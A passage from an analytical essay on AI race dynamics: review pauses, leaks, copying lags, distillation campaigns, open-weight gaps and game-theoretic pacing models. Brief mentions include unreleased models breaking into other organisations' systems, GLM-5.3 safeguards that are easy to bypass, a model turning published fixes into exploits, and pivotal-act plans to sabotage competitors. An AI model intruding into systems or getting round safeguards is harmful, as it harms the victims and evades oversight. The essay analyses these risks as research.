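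American intelligence analysts therefore estimated what Soviet industry could produce. In 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on closing the supposed missile gap in the 1960 presidential election. Satellite photographs then led analysts to lower their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961. The actual number was about four.

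By then the United States had accelerated its own missile programmes and was well ahead. It went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which now really was behind, secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference.

The analysts knew that the program existed and knew something about its capacity. They filled in the rest by assuming that their opponent had done what a determined opponent could do, and Khrushchev's boasts made that assumption seem reasonable. A rival that counts a leading developer's chips and hears its executives predict superintelligence is in much the same position.

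But caution doesn't always lead to overestimates. The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, came sooner than most American analysts had expected, and Western governments failed to discover the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s. Biological research is a closer parallel to a bounded AI task than a missile is, because it needs no launch pads and much of it has civilian uses.

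### What review adds

Each review step brings in people who would not otherwise have known about the task. The power grid repair might need engineers from several power companies as well as the leader's own staff. Outside evaluators may get deeper access. For example, one METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test how it monitors its AI agents.

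Suppose each person who knows about the plan has an independent 1% chance of revealing it. With ten people, the chance of at least one leak is just under 10%. If each of the ten reviews involves ten new people, 100 people know something and the chance is 63%. The leader could reduce the risk by using the same ten reviewers throughout, but each of them would then know the whole sequence, so a single leak could disclose the plan's purpose as well as one of its results.

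Reviewers also need records of what the AI did and which faults they found, and someone will usually write down why the leader decided to go on. These records are more useful to a rival than a photograph of a data centre, because they explain the method and may explain the purpose. Laws can require further documents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. Companies could publish some of this information and include some in confidential reports to regulators, such as those that California, New York and the European Union require.

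Some risk reports already have both confidential and public versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report with the reviewers. Each such copy improves the check on the leader but also gives spies another target.

The pauses for review give outsiders time to catch up, and this matters most when AI is fast. Suppose each task takes 0.3 weeks and a rival learns of each result four weeks after it is achieved. Without reviews, the leader finishes all ten tasks in three weeks, more than a week before the rival hears of the first result. With two weeks of review after each task, the rival hears of the first result while the leader is still reviewing the second. The leader then needs more than 18 weeks to finish and review the other eight tasks.

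## Copying the intermediate results

A rival that learns of a completed task may be able to use the result. So far in the running example, the rival has had to do all ten tasks itself. If it can copy one of the leader's results, it only has to do the later tasks.

### The copying rule

The copying lag, c, is the time between a result becoming visible and the rival having a working equivalent. Suppose result k becomes visible when its review ends, and the rival copies it and then does the remaining tasks without review. From the end of that review, the rival needs c + (N − k) × W weeks to finish and the leader needs (N − k) × (W + R) weeks. The rival finishes first if c is less than (N − k) × R, the leader's remaining review time.

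In the example, the leader finishes reviewing its first result in week 5. A rival that takes four weeks to copy it has a working equivalent in week 9. The other nine tasks take it 27 weeks, so the rival finishes in week 36, 14 weeks before the leader. It finishes when a rival that started the plan only six weeks late would, however far behind it was before copying.

| Result copied | Review time still to come | Rival finishes, with a lag of 4 weeks |
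|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 weeks | week 36 |
| 4 | 12 weeks | week 42 |
| 7 | 6 weeks | week 48 |
| 8 | 4 weeks | week 50 |
| 9 | 2 weeks | week 52 |

Early results are the most dangerous to reveal because the leader still has most of its reviews ahead of it. If the leader could hide its first seven results, a rival with a four-week lag could at best tie.

The rule assumes that having result k makes the earlier results unnecessary. That may be true of successive versions of an AI model, where the fourth version replaces the first three, but it isn't true of ten separate repairs. A patch for power grids does nothing for operating systems, so a rival that copies one patch saves itself only one task.

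The rule also assumes that the rival can do the remaining tasks as well as the leader can. The rival that copied the first result catches up in week 18, when both finish the AI work on the fourth task. After that it has nothing left to copy and must solve new problems. A rival that can only imitate never gets ahead, and it has the tenth result in week 54, four weeks after the leader.

Slower work also weakens the rival's position. If the rival needs four weeks per task instead of three, it gains only one week per task by skipping reviews and must copy the first result in less than nine weeks to win. If it needs five weeks, it gains nothing. Parrack estimated a speed ratio of 1.9 between American and Chinese companies. At that ratio, the rival would need 5.7 weeks per task and would fall further behind.

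### How results get out

Rivals can copy intermediate results most easily when the developer publishes them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI announced it with a graph showing that its performance improved as it used more computing power per answer. Davidson thinks the announcement by itself made such systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them.

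Rivals can also buy a product and take it apart. Davidson considers it unrealistic to stop another country from obtaining a few copies of a chip, a phone or a robot. But taking a chip apart reveals its design much more clearly than how to manufacture millions of chips, so the copying lag for hardware can be long even when rivals have the product.

Stealing model weights leaves a rival the least work to do. A thief with enough chips can run the stolen model almost at once. The weights don't include the training data or methods, so the thief may be unable to build the next model, but in a sequenced plan it may not need to. If the leader's AI carries out the tasks, a rival that steals it can do the remaining tasks as well as the leader can, as the copying rule assumes. Theft can also happen before a review ends. A rival that stole the first result in week 3 and could use it immediately would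 finish in week 30, though it would also have copied any faults the review had yet to find.

### Distillation

A rival that can't steal a model may still be able to distill it, which means training a weaker model on its outputs. AI companies routinely distill their own models to produce smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same if it can send the stronger model enough questions.

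Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers whose networks replaced each banned account with a new one.

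Of the three campaigns, MiniMax's was the largest, with over 13 million exchanges, followed by Moonshot's with over 3.4 million and DeepSeek's with over 150,000. All three concentrated on skills in which Claude was unusually strong, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers, both of which are useful for training.

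Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to the new model within 24 hours, so the observation lag for a product on public sale can be a day or less. The copying lag is much longer, because MiniMax still had to collect the answers, train on them and test the result.

How much the laboratories gained is uncertain. Anthropic says their apparently rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it doesn't estimate how large a part. It also has an interest in the answer, because it wants tighter American controls on chip exports, and those controls would look less effective if Chinese companies had caught up by their own ingenuity. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so it is hard to credit Claude with much of that company's progress.

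Much of the public reaction was sceptical for another reason. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes commentators who pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused over how it collected data, including in a case over scraping content from Reddit. This complaint is about fairness and does not address whether distillation works.

Moonshot has responded to the more general charge that its models are copies by saying that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came mainly from original changes to the architecture, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. He adds that Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, improved again in October 2026, after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This is evidence that Chinese models don't depend entirely on copying. It is weaker evidence that copying didn't help,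 since some distillation may have got past the defences and Moonshot could have kept answers it collected earlier.

A rival can use distillation to gain some of the skills of a model it can query. If the leader carries out its tasks with an internal model and sells access only to a weaker one, the rival has much less to train on.

### How far behind the followers are

Nobody publishes copying lags, but several researchers measure how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of AI progress and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

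The figure depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. Moonshot had launched the model on 24 October, 11 days before anyone could download it, so the company itself was less than 64 days behind the frontier. The real gap may also be larger than measured because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

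Other general measurements are similar. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private results may better predict how it would handle a new task.

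The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the best open-weight model for such work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier comparison of older models by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

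Anthropic's own researchers reported a similar case with GLM-5.3. The company had announced Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave only selected organisations access. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described the Chinese model as having strong capabilities of the same kind, with safeguards that were easy to bypass. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but that head start lasted only months.

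These gaps include everything a follower does to catch up, including its own research, so they are only a rough substitute for a copying lag. If a rival in the running example had a lag of 93 days, or about 13 weeks, it could copy any of the first three results and still finish before the leader. With a lag of six or seven months, it would lose even if it copied the first result, because the remaining reviews take only 18 weeks. With a lag of about 17 weeks, the lower end of AISI's range, copying the first result would let it win by about a week.

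So the same ten reviews might be quick enough for a plan built on cyber skills but too slow for one built on general ability. The margins are so thin that a leader couldn't safely rely on either conclusion.

### Repairs that reveal flaws

For some results, the lag is days. A software repair reveals where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. In the running example, the leader repairs power grid software in its fourth task. A rival can copy the repair for its own grid without harming the leader, but it may also learn from the repair how to attack every power company that hasn't installed it yet.

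In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), they scheduled the fixes after news of the flaws leaked.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. The timing is consistent with attackers learning about the flaw from the fixes, but doesn't prove it, because the leak had already given some of them a head start and working demonstrations of the attack were also appearing.

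Meanwhile, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to check that it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many servers also ran outdated versions. A month later, a related flaw reopened the attack path that the fixes had closed (Arghire, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, 2026).

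An experiment with Firefox isolates the effect of the repair better. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in its source code before users receive the updated browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version came out. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 per version once the experiment was set up. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours.

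Attacks on the most recent versions needed an unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes. The researchers reported that flaw, and Mozilla repaired it. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser at a similar cost of about $100,000. Still, when a rival can exploit a result in less than two days, a leader that publishes its repairs one at a time has a serious problem.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install, then distributing them quickly. The leader would therefore finish the two-week review before making the code public, because a rival who sees the code earlier can attack while people are still checking the repair. After release, the plan's safety depends on how fast power companies install the software, which the leader may not control.

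### Computing power, factories and installed defences

Ideas and software are easier to copy than physical equipment. A rival may know exactly how the leader trained a model and still lack the chips to train its own. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power is what holds them back. It cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

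Some observers expect shortages to push Chinese companies towards more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to such methods, and that AI systems will need it too as they take over more of the research. Distillation also requires chips, to process the answers and to train on them. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which would cover the 20 weeks of review in the running example at least twice. Both this estimate and the one of distillation's value come from a company that competes with the laboratories it wants to restrict.

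Chinese laboratories have been able to get round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases, to a year or more.

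In the running example, such a delay would matter more than a longer copying lag. If every task took the rival twice as long, it would need six weeks per task, while the leader needs five, including review. The rival would then fall further behind with every task, however quickly it had copied the first result. But an advantage in chips, like any advantage in speed, protects the leader less when AI work is fast and review takes most of the time.

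Factories take even longer to copy. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) estimates that a semiconductor plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. A rival that stole the plans on the first day would still have to build the facility. The leader has to build too, so a plan that includes a factory won't be finished in 50 weeks unless AI greatly speeds up construction. But the leader still benefits, because a rival can no longer catch up within a few weeks by stealing a design.

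Defences are hard to undo once installed. When most power companies have installed a sound repair, a rival can read it, copy it and search it for mistakes, but can't remove it from their computers. The leader therefore gains more from ten million installed copies than from keeping the program secret. The difficulty is getting the repair widely installed before attackers use what they have learned from it.

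### Whether growth can outrun copying

Economic growth might also be hard for rivals to copy, since a large economy can invest more and so grow larger. Davidson asked whether a country that led in AI could come to dominate by outgrowing everyone else, without attacking anyone.

Under ordinary exponential growth, if two economies both grow at 3% a year and one starts twice as large, it remains twice as large. But Davidson expects growth to accelerate if AI and robots can do all work, because output can then buy more labour, which produces more output. He illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

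Suppose that k is 0.1, time is in years, and the two economies start at sizes 2 and 1. After four years the larger one is at 10 and the smaller one at about 1.7, so the ratio between them has risen from two to six. Six months later the ratio is 11. The smaller economy is still five years behind, much as the second car in Kokotajlo's comparison stays three seconds behind the first, but when growth is this fast, a constant delay produces a very large difference in size. The equation can't hold forever, since it makes the larger economy infinite after five years, and most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

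Trade complicates the argument because the United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves, form a larger economy and grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks AI could plausibly raise the American share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than that. Every country also depends on foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines. Cutting those ties would be expensive, but a leader might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance.

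Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can adopt working technologies that the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the 20th century. The leader's own companies would help them. AI could supply plenty of intellectual work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies would therefore compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, which would then build the new robots in Germany.

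Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The government would have to block profitable sales, which he thinks is most likely if allied countries extended the existing chip controls or a small group seized power.

One commenter replied that copying would be too slow to matter, because engineers who take a foreign product apart work at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, the product would be obsolete long before the engineers had learned to make it. Spies would also have less to steal once AI systems did the secret work and few people understood it.

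Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that copying a technology should speed up at least as much as inventing it, since the copier starts with more clues. The commenter thought that AI six months behind the leader's would still be far too weak. Davidson agreed this was plausible if software improved explosively, but expected the followers to get comparable AI once that improvement slowed. If industrial growth continued for years after that, they could still catch up.

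The commenter's argument is weaker if the leader stops for review. The ten reviews extend the running example to 23 weeks, even with fast AI. The leader's reviewers work at human speed, so engineers who also work at human speed can copy a good deal in that time.

Another reader objected that economic size doesn't give control over a country with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He thought a large enough economic lead would eventually bring the technology to disable an opponent's nuclear forces, but called this more speculative.

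Sytsma modeled the dispute about growth and copying. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that eventually leaves the follower with no policy that can restore the balance, at least not in time to matter. The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Copying shrinks the quality gap. The gaps can widen because wider use of AI provides experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use.

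When hardware is plentiful and both gaps tend to shrink by themselves, the follower catches up if the product of the two closing rates is greater than the product of the two feedback strengths. Suppose that each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year without feedback, so the product of the rates is 0.04. If each feedback has a strength of 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If each has a strength of 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though its technology is spreading as fast as before. When hardware is scarce, the leader can also pull away by spending its extra income on more hardware.

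Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with values drawn from wide ranges. The follower caught up in only about 20% of the runs, and a longer head start hardly changed that share. The leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 96% of those cases, AI progress reinforced itself faster than copying could erode the lead.

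These percentages aren't probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. One parameter in the model sets the balance between self-reinforcing progress and copying. He sampled it uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value makes a technological lead self-reinforcing, so five-eighths of the runs favoured the leader in this respect from the start. Someone who thought copying would usually prevail could choose a different range and find convergence in most runs.

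In the model, when AI progress reinforced itself, the leader took about ten years on average to reach 100 times the follower's income, and longer in other cases. If the follower restricted the leader's technology and hardware once the leader had five times its income, it could often prevent that extreme outcome when ordinary investment was driving the gap. Medium-strength restrictions succeeded in about 68% of those cases, but in only 6% of cases with self-reinforcing AI progress. A 50-week sequenced plan could start self-reinforcing growth, but the leader would then have to keep its technology from spreading for years after the last review.

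## Moving first

A rival can try to finish before the leader instead of waiting to copy its results. In the running example so far, the rival skips every review to do this. A real rival would weigh its chance of winning against the danger of unchecked work, and it would have to guess what the leader intends and how far ahead the leader is.

### Fear of a pivotal act

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch considered an AI company that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. It might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to destroy their hardware. Critch argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Employees change jobs, so competitors learn of the plan.

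He expected competitors to race, because each wants some control over the future and a chance to apply its own ideas about making AI safe. They would also fear being injured if an attack on their hardware went wrong. Both reactions would make them more desperate and less careful. Once the company's own staff had a powerful system, they would also feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence. In a sequenced plan, that pressure would be a reason to skip the remaining reviews.

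Critch accepts that humanity should have some way to shut down a runaway AI, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to build it. He suggested that a company could show its surprising new capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubted this in the comments. Governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. Wentworth thought AI would be harder to regulate than virus research, because people already know what a plague looks like and there is no giant economic incentive to do the virus research.

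Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act without counting the effects of the intention that must come before it. Wentworth agreed that the intention would cause problems, but thought the two strategies should be compared by how much each reduces the chance of human extinction. He believed that aiming to act alone made a successful pivotal act more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react.

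Neither Critch nor Wentworth estimated how much rivals could do in response, which depends on how long the act takes. Frightened competitors have no time to race if everything happens in a day, but a 50-week plan gives them most of a year. Critch's objection is therefore more serious for a sequenced plan than for the sudden act Wentworth seems to have had in mind.

Another commenter proposed a compromise in which nobody should found a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that finds itself able to perform one should do so. He didn't think this would speed up the race, because well-meaning teams would be equally happy for any other well-meaning team to act. His reasoning requires the teams to agree on who is well-meaning, which seems unlikely when one is American and another Chinese.

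### When a small lead makes a rival give up

A rival may drop out instead of racing the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) finds conditions under which a firm gives up as soon as it sees that another is ahead, however small the lead.

In the basic model, two firms do research to win the same patent. Research costs a fixed amount per day, and a firm's daily chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both kept working until one succeeded, both would expect a loss.

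Suppose firm one starts a day earlier. The firms' prospects improve with experience, so firm one is the first to reach the point where it would break even by continuing against an active competitor. After that it will never quit, and firm two, which has not yet reached its own break-even point, would have to drop out. Since both firms can foresee this, firm two does better to stay out from the beginning. It gives up a real chance of making the discovery first, because that chance is worth less than the cost of pursuing it.

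The argument fails if firm two can overtake, for example through a jump in progress. If the research has two stages and the first ends with a random breakthrough, firm two may make that breakthrough before the more experienced firm, which may then quit. Firm two can therefore have good reason to compete for at least part of the race.

Delayed information also makes overtaking possible. In another version of the model, each firm can take one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm can see its competitor's earlier moves but not its current one. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then continues at the slower, cheaper pace. A firm that is one step behind sometimes takes a double step, because it might catch up before the leader can respond. When the firms are level, both take two steps per period, at least near the end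 of the race.

For example, suppose the patent is worth 100, a double step costs 10 and a single step costs 4. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes a single step and the follower a double step, they tie, and each has a half chance of getting the patent. In equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing only its own strategy, the leader takes an unnecessary double step 80% of the time and the follower tries to catch up only 12% of the time. The follower gains nothing on average by trying, because it pays 10 for a 20% chance of a tie worth 50. As the information delay shrinks towards zero, the follower always drops out unless the two firms are level.

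### A leader that can drop its reviews

A leader that always stops for review can't guarantee it will stay ahead. In the running example, a rival that starts 13 weeks late will overtake it. If the leader has promised never to skip a review, its visible lead gives this rival no reason to give up.

The leader could instead be ready to drop its reviews if it discovers that the rival is racing. Each review uses two weeks of its 13-week lead, so it can do six and still finish first. By week 33 it has reviewed six results and finished the AI work on the seventh task. If it skips the remaining reviews, it finishes the last three tasks nine weeks later, in week 42, a week before the rival. The rival started in week 13, so the leader wins if it learns of the race within 20 weeks. A rival that understands this has much less reason to start.

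But if the rival races anyway, the leader has to leave its last four results unreviewed, and these may be the most dangerous ones. A leader that cares enough about safety to review everything may also struggle to convince anyone that it would stop reviewing, so the threat works best for a leader that is less careful than it would like to be.

The patent model also assumes that a firm can't return to the race once it has stopped, but an AI company can pause and start again when the leader resumes its reviews. The loser of a patent race gets nothing, whereas an AI company can make good money in second place, as companies with slightly weaker models do now. Both differences make rivals less likely to give up for good.

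### Whether it helps to know who is ahead

The follower in a patent race gives up because it knows it is behind. Such knowledge can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows this with a model of two states competing to develop a powerful military technology.

Each state has a research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The winner uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability that this doesn't cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, both states get 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so with an enmity of 0.9 the loser gets 0.1.

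The better performer usually wins, but luck matters too. If the two states' performances are a and b, the state with performance a wins with probability e^(ma) / (e^(ma) + e^(mb)). The parameter m measures how much a small lead counts. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues call m the "decisiveness" of the race, but it doesn't measure whether rivals can later undo the result.

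They compared three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. When each knows only its own, a weak state cuts corners on safety because its opponent is probably stronger, while a strong state can be careful. When both capabilities are public, the states respond to the gap between them.

Making capabilities public reduces competition between states that find they are far apart, since reducing safety would hardly change who wins. But it leads states that find they are close to cut safety drastically. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one that is only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1 and so accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

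Which effect is larger depends on m. In the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. The states always do at least as well when neither knows its own capability as when each knows only its own, because a state that can't tell whether its efforts will matter has little reason to take risks.

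To illustrate these effects, the paper cites the missile gap as a race made worse by secrecy and the space race as a case of a small difference that everyone could see. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the first American satellite followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built one nuclear weapon by 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

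These cases fit the model but don't test it. Few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known about its programme. Sputnik also humiliated the United States and demonstrated Soviet rocket power, and either effect might have caused the American rush without any calculation about the size of the gap.

The importance of a small lead can change during a project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough that the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this to be improbable, and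 the project went ahead with its first test even though the scientists were still worried.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should disclose their capabilities early, while progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer in the final stages. This need not conflict with the copying rule, under which early results are the most dangerous to reveal. Their model covers only the disclosure of how capable each side is, and a rival needs a method in order to copy. A leader could let outside evaluators report its progress without revealing its methods, much as Anthropic tried to do with METR's assessment of its research.

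Another version of the model is closer to a sequenced plan, because both states carry out risky tests during the race. Either state's carelessness can then cause a disaster, even if that state loses. When the states are hostile, both spend less on safety, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In the running example, the leader might review all ten results and win the race, but still suffer a disaster because the rival failed to check something.

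### Pacing and racing

The races described so far end when somebody wins. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two AI firms that compete indefinitely and can change speed at any time. They wrote the paper after Amodei, who later delayed Anthropic's own training run, called on the industry to slow down. They wanted to know when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

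Each firm can develop its technology at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Unless that happens, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its competitor's.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. A firm following the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level with each other and with safety knowledge advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If they are somewhat ahead of it, they pause until it catches up. If they are far ahead, they race, because the benefit of waiting would not justify the delay.

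Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may push on for a while, but if safety knowledge isn't too far behind, it eventually slows or pauses and lets the other firm catch up. This is a problem for a sequenced plan that needs its lead, as in the running example, where the leader wants to be careful and still finish first. In the model, the leader obtains lasting restraint by giving up its advantage.

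The level of risk determines which strategies can last. At low risk, each firm would rather race even if it could count on the other to pace itself, so pacing can't last. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but both firms racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its competitor never did. Faster progress in safety knowledge and greater patience also favour pacing.

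At intermediate risk, a cautious leader can't count on its example being enough to slow a rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a firm starts with a small lead and is level with safety knowledge. If its competitor always races, racing at once is worth 0.3448 per unit of the firm's initial profit rate, while slowing down until the competitor catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race unless it expects the competitor to slow down in return.

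As an invented example, suppose that a firm's profit rate is e^(0.5A − 0.45B), where A is its own capability and B is its competitor's. Safety knowledge advances at a speed of 0.5, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1. The lower boundary is then (1 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.45) = 0.025, and the upper boundary is (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25. If the risk of disaster is a constant 0.1 per unit of time whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, the firms are in the intermediate region.

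If both firms pace forever, each earns 1 / (0.1 − 0.5 × 0.05), or 13.33 times its current profit rate. If both race forever, each earns 1 / (0.1 − 0.05 + 0.1), or 6.67 times that rate. Both would prefer that they both pace, but each has to believe that the other will.

### How long progress can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh studied the gap between internal and public models by assuming that each firm sees its competitor's progress only after a fixed delay, when the competitor deploys it. Both firms start by pacing, and each will race if it discovers that the other has raced.

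A firm that breaks the arrangement can race undetected for the whole delay. In the example, it gains half a unit of capability on its competitor per unit of time, and it keeps this lead after the competitor finds out and starts racing too. If the delay is L and the risk is 0.1, cheating is worth (20 × e^(0.075L) − 13.33) times the current profit rate, while pacing is worth 13.33 times that rate. With a delay of 2, the multiple for cheating is 9.90, so the firm does better to keep pacing. With a delay of 4, it rises to 13.66, which makes cheating slightly more profitable.

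The two are equal when L is about 3.84, so pacing can last only if the delay is at most about 3.84. If the risk is 0.2, cheating is worth 40 − 36 × e^(−0.025L), and the limit rises to about 12.0.

| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Value of racing forever | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.29 | none |
| 0.05 | 10.00 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 6.67 | 3.84 |
| 0.2 | 4.00 | 12.0 |
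| 0.25 | 3.33 | any |

One unit of delay in the model is the time a firm needs at full speed to raise its capability by one. This unit has no set length in weeks or years, so the limit of 3.84 can't be compared with the four-week observation lag used earlier. But the finding that firms can tolerate longer delays when they fear disaster more still applies.

Fudenberg and Koh recommend that firms commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, perhaps through evaluators such as METR who work inside the company. In their model, a shorter delay never makes pacing harder.

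They also assume that a hidden model doesn't affect profits or risk until the firm deploys it. Real companies already use unreleased models for research, which could help a cheating firm build a larger lead than the example allows. Pacing would then survive only a shorter delay. On the other hand, unreleased models have already broken into other organisations' systems. If hidden models can cause the disaster, cheating is also more dangerous for the cheating firm, and so less tempting.

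### Slow detection and distrust

Agreeing to stop is difficult even when everyone would like to. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that it would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with these remarks and then examines why stopping together is hard.

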